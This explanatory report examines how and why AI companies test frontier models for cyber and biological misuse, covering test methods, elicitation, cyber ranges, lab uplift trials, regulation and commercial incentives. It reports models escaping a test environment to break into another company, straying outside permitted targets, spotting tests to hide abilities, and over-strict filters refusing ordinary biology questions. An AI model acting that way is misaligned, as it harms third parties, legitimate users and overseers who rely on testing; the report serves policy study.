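# Why AI companies do or do not test their models for cyber and biological misuse when the law leaves it to them

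## Which cyber and biological tests exist, and which does the law require?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build these models and test whether they could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. In both fields, the skills that would help an attacker are also skills that ordinary customers pay for. Programmers want a model that can find software flaws so they can fix them, and biologists want one that can explain why a cell culture died. A company therefore cannot easily remove the harmful uses while keeping the legitimate ones.

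Companies do much of this testing under voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliged them to make. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a company's own policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does about them. It usually sets thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Test results normally appear in a system card (some companies say "model card"), the report that a company publishes along with a model.

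Outside testers do part of the work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement with the companies. Its American counterpart is CAISI, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology that has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Private firms also sell tests. But AI companies make most of the decisions about testing, and a company that pays for a test would be hurt by an alarming result, which can delay a release or force restrictions on a product. It therefore matters which kind of test a company chooses and how much of that choice the law removes.

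### Kinds of test, from cheap to costly

The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers. A developer can quickly run a new model through a large set and compare its score with the previous model's. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models refuse biological requests, describes one such set, GPQA, with about 105 graduate-level biology questions that its makers vetted so that a web search would not give away the answers. Question sets measure a model's knowledge but don't show whether someone could act on its answers.

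In cybersecurity, the nearest equivalent is a short practical exercise called capture-the-flag. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to find the flaw and retrieve the text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any at that level. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that these exercises may be approaching saturation, the point at which every new model scores near the top and the scores no longer distinguish a somewhat capable model from a much more capable one.

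Expert red-teaming costs more because it takes days or weeks of a specialist's time. The specialist, such as a virologist or a professional who breaks into networks with the owners' consent, tries to get dangerous help out of a model and then judges how much that help would benefit a real attacker. Experts notice things that no fixed list of questions contains, but their results are hard to compare because teams with different skills will find different things.

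Harder tests include simulated attacks on whole networks, which testers call cyber ranges, and searches for unknown flaws in real products. The security firm Irregular tests models at several levels of difficulty, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how much the results depend on the level. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 small, well-defined challenges at least once. On scenarios that require a complete attack, including recovery from failed steps, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On real software and hardware, it solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones.

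The most expensive tests are controlled trials with people. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with either an AI model or the internet alone, and compare how they do. Only these trials directly measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available to them. Such trials are few and mostly small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies from 2023 to 2026 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Two of the laboratory studies it lists had eight and ten participants. Findings range from no significant uplift to a 4.16-fold gain in novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks, with a ratio of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in between.

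### Capability tests, safeguard tests and elicitation

Any of these methods can test either a model's capabilities or its safeguards. A capability test measures what a model could do for an attacker if it did not refuse, so testers switch off the refusals and filters or use a version of the model without them. A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse. *BioTIER* is a safeguard test for biology. For cyber misuse, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

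That is a large improvement, though OpenAI chose the requests itself. Of those requests, 8.5% still got through, and an attacker who fails can rephrase and try again unless monitoring catches the attempts. The figure also doesn't measure how much damage a successful request could do, and assessing that requires the capability test.

For an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, a test of what the model can do matters far more than a test of what it refuses to do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the developer Reflection, reports that its model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over many kinds of harm, but someone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

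Capability tests can show that a model has an ability more conclusively than they can show that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network can break into that network, whatever the test's method, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have a tester who did not bring it out. Testers call bringing it out elicitation, which includes the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the computing allowed for each. Weak elicitation understates the danger and costs less than thorough elicitation. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* adds the skill of the person using the model and concludes that testers should disclose such limits along with the score.

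In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explains that it caps each task in its suite of short cyber exercises at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The cap keeps results comparable from year to year. AISI says that the cap, together with a simple software set-up around the model, understates what models can do. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that the suite no longer yields a usable measurement. A company that used a similar cap without explaining its effect could publish a reassuring score without stating anything false.

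Testers cannot solve every problem by using more computing power. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use and that they exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. A low score is reassuring only if the tester tried hard to elicit the dangerous ability, reported how hard they tried, and had some reason to think the model was not behaving differently because of the test.

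### AISI's 32-step network attack

The best-known cyber range is AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulation of a company network. The model must explore the network, steal credentials and move from machine to machine to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, and the scoring groups them into nine milestones so that a model earns credit for partial progress (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, forty times the cap on the short exercises.

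In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Performance was still rising when the token budget ran out, and AISI expected a larger budget to raise it further.

A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, on which the earlier version had failed every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, chance could account for much of the gap between three completions and six, but it is unlikely to explain the newer checkpoint's success on the second range as well. A test result applies to one version of a model, and a company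 may keep improving the model after testing ends.

The model began with access to the range's network, which a real attacker must first obtain. Nobody defended the network, it lacked common protective software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it access, but said it could not tell how the model would fare against well-defended ones.

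AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it announced that models had solved the hardest one too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion; GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range had taken five months to design and build, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so most of the cost of this kind of test is in building the range.

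Zero Energy partly addresses the objection to the earlier range because its machines had automated protection, but it still had no human security team. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further caveats: AISI had turned off one of the Windows security features for technical reasons, the network lacked the cloud services most companies now use, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems more easily than the designers intended. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair in that better tools or a human guide could draw more out of the models, but it is less obviously fair given that the configuration error made the task easier.

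### The laboratory trial of Hong and colleagues

Biology has no equivalent of the cyber range, a software imitation of a company network that is realistic enough to attack, because growing cells takes people, equipment and weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of uplift so far.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants any techniques. They attempted five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from a known genetic sequence,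 using a harmless laboratory virus as a stand-in. Three tasks formed the core sequence. The researchers registered the design in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so this was a capability test.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That gap was just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a model built after seeing the data, and estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task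 by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI access reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

Too few people finished for the trial to show that AI models do not help novices in the laboratory. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is still evidence against a very large effect from the models of that time.

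Elicitation is a problem here too, because the novices did it themselves, after four hours of training in the use of AI models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to look at, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Relying on novices is defensible, since an untrained attacker might use the models no better, but the result then describes what those users got from the models, not the most that the models could have contributed. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to manage. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the trial's funders and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

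*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task in the trial, assembling DNA from ready-made pieces. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right pieces and that only 12 of them then succeeded, which pointed to a lack of manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces with the right method, which makes the success rate 41%. Much of the trouble came from the models' wrong advice, and according to the paper, 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current models, though the reanalysis does not show that a repeat of the trial would find large uplift.

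Computer-based trials, by contrast, have found large effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites one in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. CSIS describes another in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol. Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out. Still, a company in 2026 could report a fourfold effect on biological uplift or none, depending on which kind of trial it cited or ran.

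### What the law demands in December 2026

A legislature that wants companies to test their models can require a test, a plan (a policy that the company must have and perhaps follow), a public or private report on what the company did, or an audit by someone else. Only the first directly makes anyone run a test, and of the laws discussed here, only the European one explicitly requires it.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The article does not mention biological weapons or hacking, but the Code of Practice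 of July 2025, which sets out one accepted way to comply, covers both. Under its safety chapter, signatories must examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and offensive cyber capability, among other risks. The chapter also calls for testing that draws out a model's capabilities as fully as a realistic attacker could, independent evaluators in many cases, and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office.

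Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but those that don't must show by other means that they comply with Article 55. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding information, evaluating models itself and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 55 does not explicitly require a company to run a network range or a laboratory trial. What counts as the state of the art is debatable, and the trials above show that specialists have not agreed on it in biology.

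California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it does not prescribe any test. The framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, including help with biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It affects testing indirectly, because a company that says in its framework that it will run a certain test breaks the law if it skips that test. This gives a cautious legal department some reason to promise less, and the company can do so because it writes the framework itself and may change it, provided that it publishes the new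 version with a justification.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law in requiring companies to publish a framework and report safety incidents, in New York's case within 72 hours, but neither law prescribes particular tests. Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit from 2028. An audit can reveal that a company never ran a test it had promised. Whether it can also reveal that the company ran a test badly depends on the auditor's standard. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework will pass a company that fully follows a weak one.

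No US federal statute requires a company to test a model for cyber or biological misuse. The June 2026 executive order and the voluntary White House Accord of September are not statutes, and the bills before Congress are not yet law.

A company that sells in both Europe and California must therefore evaluate its most capable models, publish a framework and tell the truth about the results. It is still largely free to decide which tests to run, how much computing to allow, how many experts to hire and whether to pay for a trial with people. For example, Reflection's report on Beam covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. It lists a separate cyber evaluation by Irregular but no outside evaluation devoted to biology.

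The law is least settled for models that a company uses only internally. The European duties mainly cover models that a provider places on the market. A recital of the Act states that models with systemic risk should always fall under these duties, but it is uncertain how far that applies to a model that is never released. California's law goes further by requiring the developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of that risk, but the law does not specify what the assessment must contain. Models can cause harm before release. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

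## What does a company gain by testing?

The law leaves most choices about testing to the companies, so how well they test depends largely on what they expect to gain. A company can use what it learns from a test, for example to repair a weak filter. It can also benefit when customers, employees, investors or officials hear that it has tested and respond favorably. People outside the company often can't tell a thorough test from a weak one, so they may respond just as favorably to either.

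### Finding a danger early

Testing before release lets a company find a misuse risk while it can still retrain the model, tighten its filters or limit who receives it without disrupting anything customers have built. If the company finds the risk after release, attackers may already be using the model, and withdrawing it interrupts service to paying customers. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw it at all.

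GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built to find and exploit security flaws, shows how a company can use what it learns from testing. The industrial security firm Dragos tried OpenAI's less restricted cyber models in a mock power plant, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber found two unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage protective relays, and OpenAI refined the model's safeguards afterwards. OpenAI also trained the model with a simulation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. GPT-6 Cyber strayed outside the permitted targets in about one in 1,400 of OpenAI's own tests, compared with about one in 18 for its predecessor. The improvement may be smaller in real use if the tests resembled the training.

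Some of the expertise comes from governments. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had worked voluntarily with AISI and CAISI to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*).

Better testing can also let a company block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safety filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85%, according to the Hindustan Times. A company that cannot tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones has to refuse both, which gives biologists a reason to buy from a competitor.

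A test that prevented a major attack or an outbreak would save a company far more, because lawsuits and new regulation would probably follow such a disaster. Nobody can measure that saving directly, because the disaster never happened. Smaller disruptions give some idea of the stakes. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report in the Los Angeles Times, describes how OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after its agents had broken into outside systems. Governments can also interrupt sales. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page includes an apology to customers dating from a period when US export controls made the earlier Mythos 5 unavailable.

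The prospect of disaster is still a weaker motive for testing than it seems. Testing can itself cause an incident, and the Hugging Face break-in began with a cyber test. New regulation also tends to apply to a whole industry, so a careful company may face new rules because of a careless rival's mistake.

### Reputation with staff, customers and investors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says responsible practices help the company recruit. The blogger thezvi quotes his account from 30 November 2026 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asked them to tell this to the companies they had turned down, and those companies then became much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

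The account is plausible, but it is an executive's recollection and contains no numbers. As thezvi points out, a job candidate at Anthropic has a reason to praise such a practice whether or not it was the deciding factor in choosing the company.

Employees can also damage a company when they lose confidence in it. The Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a public post calling for a pause in development. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. A company would struggle to reassure these employees with a weak test, because some of them run the tests.

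A company that delays a release for safety testing can earn a lasting reputation for caution. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic held back its first Claude model for more safety testing, and about three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but it also persuaded many people in AI safety that the company put safety ahead of money.

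There is less evidence that investors reward caution. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told AP that the leading companies present themselves as the safest bet for investors and for the chipmakers and technology firms that supply their computing. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on 30 November, the day it announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy them. At most, the price rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic had warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue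 and slow its progress relative to competitors.

### Influence over future rules

A company that already tests can show legislators a working example. If they copy it, the company has little to change, while a rival without a testing programme must build one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told TIME in 2024 that he hoped the company's safety framework would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies, and California has since made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. This fits Amodei's plan but doesn't prove that Anthropic's example caused the law.

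Amodei's proposals have since become much more demanding. On 30 November he suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and government authority to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders argued the same day for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. A company with large testing teams has an advantage in this debate because it knows from experience what tests cost and what they can find. Legislators with few experts of their own may find its claims hard to challenge.

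### Why a high cyber score sells a product

Attackers and defenders need the same cybersecurity skills, so a test that reveals an alarming ability also shows that the model can do something customers want. The company can therefore restrict general access to that ability on safety grounds and sell it to defenders.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Claude Project Glasswing*. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, although Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations.

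The product page for Mythos 5.2, the current version, lists cyber test results among the selling points of the model, which is sold to vetted security teams and life scientists. On CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61%. According to a footnote, the companies' scores come from different tasks, so the two can't be fairly compared.

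OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of marketing through fear. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared the restricted release to threatening people with a bomb and offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Less than three weeks after that report, OpenAI launched Daybreak, its own programme for defenders.

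Daybreak's sales page uses a safety test as advertising. Under the heading "Frontier performance", OpenAI's *Daybreak* states that GPT-5.6 Sol completed AISI's 32-step attack simulation in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. (AISI had reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.)

Customers also pay for fewer refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained that frontier models refused legitimate work. OpenAI responded in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, the programme's most permissive tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the new model completed 95% of a set of advanced attack requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2% in the more restricted Daybreak Blue tier. Approved security firms can build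 these models into their own products, and Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco among the partners.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of customers and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. A customer could reasonably take that rating as a reason to buy the model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the same announcement described 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser and working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

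These programmes include a lot of free work. OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source security, and it looks for flaws in open-source software at its own expense. A company that restricts a model also gives up sales to everyone outside the programme, so it does not automatically profit from finding that its model is dangerous.

A company that wants to sell a model for its cyber ability has a reason to bring out that ability fully in testing, because a weak score would undersell the product. This partly offsets the temptation to test lightly. The incentive applies only to capability tests, though, and it could lead a company to exaggerate. Outside testers help limit exaggeration by publishing their own results. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (News Times, 2026) reports that AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days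 after Anthropic announced the model, and that security experts cited them widely.

### Does biology work the same way?

Companies also sell biological capabilities that they restrict to approved users. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, in April 2026, and in May it released Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted developers and government partners access for pandemic preparedness work. Life scientists can apply through Anthropic's verification programme to use capabilities that its filters normally block.

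But a test result that reveals a danger is less likely to help sell a model in biology than in cyber security. Drug companies will pay for a model that designs proteins, and the Mythos 5.2 product page accordingly lists a protein-design score of 85.1%. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured whether models help untrained people carry out the steps for producing a virus, an ability with no obvious commercial buyer. Defence is also slower in biology. Mozilla began fixing Firefox soon after OpenAI reported the flaws, whereas a newly made pathogen might need a vaccine that takes months or years to develop and distribute. A company therefore has less commercial reason to pay for an expensive biological uplift trial than for a hard cyber test.

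The UK AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced in October 2026, shows what companies can gain in this field without such a trial. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them. According to the official description, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, OpenAI's £100 million consists of computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support.

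The laboratory will spend the credits on the companies' own models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. If running the models costs less than the credits' face value, the contribution costs the companies less than the headline figure. The contribution also introduces government scientists to the models and brings the companies closer to officials. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that the same funding package gives an extra £120 million to AISI, which tests both companies' models.

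The laboratory may still be a good use of the companies' resources, since its first two tasks could help scientists detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines faster. But neither task involves testing frontier models for misuse, so the commitments are evidence that the companies will support biological defence and little evidence of how thoroughly they test their own models.

### Are the warnings sincere or commercial?

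Critics argue that companies publicise danger because it helps them. In June 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic filed preliminary applications to sell shares, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called their talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing" (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*). Rolfes told AP in September that the largest companies use safety to keep out smaller competitors. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and startups can't.

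Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly power, told Tom's Hardware in November that many of these views are "very genuinely held", but he warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". The article, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, also cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. Rules restricting open models would protect the companies from cheaper competition, whatever their reasons for supporting such rules.

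The companies can reply that they have warned about AI for years and that their caution has hurt their business. Anthropic withheld Claude in 2022, long before it offered shares to the public, and OpenAI has called for an international AI authority since 2023. Amodei wrote in a November essay that pausing general release of new advanced models has led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He published the essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so its purpose cannot have been to attract buyers for the initial offering, though executives still care about the share price after an offering.

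Outsiders have trouble checking how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knew the original date for training its next model, and that the company continued its commercial releases through the autumn. Amodei has also said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. That may be true, but Anthropic was selling Mythos Preview to selected partners for part of that time. The prospectus is better evidence, because it mentioned the training delay a month before the essay and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

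A company's motive doesn't settle whether its warning is true. AISI sells no frontier model, and its tests confirmed that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended networks. Motive matters more for predicting what a company will do when a thorough test would hurt sales, and several kinds of evidence would help there:

- Evaluators with access to training schedules and internal decisions could confirm that a delay was real and estimate what it cost.
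- Warnings about dangers that the company cannot turn into a product, or about the failure of its own safeguards, would be hard to explain as advertising.
- A company that wanted to burden startups would oppose exemptions for small developers, so support for such exemptions would count against Sacks's charge.
- Support for testers whom the company does not choose would count in its favour.

Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI and now works at the evaluation organisation Transluce, told AP in September that the companies wanted to set their own auditing terms and choose their evaluators. By the end of November, however, Amodei was calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations that they license. If Congress adopted this proposal, it would place a greater burden on Anthropic than testing on the company's own terms. Until then, it places very little burden on Anthropic,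 and sincere concern and commercial interest would each lead the company to propose it.

### Which gains require a good test?

A company can only fix the dangers its tests find. If the tests fail to draw out what a model can do, the company may know no more about the model's dangers than its customers do, and a reassuring system card will not deter an attacker. To fix problems early and avoid disaster, the company therefore has to test both capabilities and safeguards well.

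A model sold for cybersecurity work has to be good at it, because the buyer's security team will soon notice if it finds nothing useful. The buyer has less reason to examine how well the company prevents others from misusing the model. A company can therefore profit from an excellent test of the model's capabilities even if its test of the safeguards is mediocre. Employees and government testers can judge both tests more closely if the company lets them see the details.

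Most investors, business customers and legislators see only the published result, so a long system card and a well-known outside tester may impress them even if the tester had little time or the company chose easy tests. Public contributions such as those to the Biosecurity Lab can earn goodwill without any test of the company's models. A company that hopes its own practice will become law may even gain more from an easy test than from a good one, because the law would then be cheaper to follow.

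## What does testing cost a company?

A company has to pay for a thorough test, but for the largest developers that expense is probably the smallest burden of testing. The company also has to delay the release while the testers work, and a bad result can oblige it to add safeguards that slow the model down or annoy customers. The test itself can also cause damage, or produce documents that a state attorney general later quotes in court.

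### Experts, computing and laboratories

Published prices are scarce, and most concern cyber tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* gives some figures from Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp. Someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, with the Russian and North Korean governments bidding up the price. At that rate, a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it. One frontier AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper for the company, but the test would then run on other people's systems.

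Computing is the other large expense in cyber testing. The 100 million tokens allowed for each attempt at AISI's 32-step network attack would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Claude Mythos Preview's list price, depending on how many the model read and how many it wrote. A developer pays less than list price to run its own model, but it gives up computing that could have served customers or trained the next model. An attempt can also cost much less, as with the $168 runs on AISI's hardest range.

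Companies can save computing power by limiting how much testers can use a model. Testers told Axios that they often share one connection with other testing teams and soon reach its usage cap, so they cannot finish a large evaluation before release. Such limits are a form of weak elicitation, testing that does not fully draw out what a model can do.

In biological testing, the main expense is people. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone had attended every session. More computers would not have shortened the trial much, because they can't make cells grow faster.

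These sums are small for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure that thezvi cites in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A testing programme that cost $10 million a quarter would take less than 0.1% of that. A startup with a capable model and few customers would find the same programme much harder to afford.

### Delay

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, about $183 million a day, gives a rough idea of what delaying a release costs. Customers keep paying for the existing models during a delay, so the company loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought. If the new model would have raised sales by 5%, each week of delay would cost about $64 million, more than thirty times the price of Canal's 20 flaws at the top of his range. Some of those sales would only be postponed, and others would go to a rival whose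 model came out first.

The 5% is an assumption, but a week of waiting would cost more than most tests even if the effect were much smaller. A company therefore saves more by shortening the test than by hiring cheaper testers. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks. Anthropic has warned investors that AI could speed up its research "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

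Testing during training could shorten the wait at the end. Some evaluators recommend it for a different reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model can already cause harm during training or internal tests. But an early test cannot fully replace a late one, because the model keeps improving, as Mythos Preview did between AISI's two tests.

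### What a bad result triggers

Anthropic's filters against biological misuse show how expensive a worrying test result can be, and how far engineering can reduce the expense. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological or similar weapon. It therefore applied ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards in its safety framework, which includes the filters, known as safety classifiers.

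*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then redesigned the system so that a check using little computing screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) puts the extra computing at about 1% and wrongful refusals at 0.05% of harmless requests. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, the first version would add $237 million and the redesigned one about $10 million.

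These averages cover all users, most of whom never ask about biology. Suppose that 1% of requests concern biology and that all the wrongful refusals fall on them. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean the model refuses one legitimate biology question in twenty. The real distribution may be less extreme, but a biologist who works with the model all day will meet far more refusals than the average user. The averages for one model may also not hold for the next. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the redesign, had overly strict biology filters.

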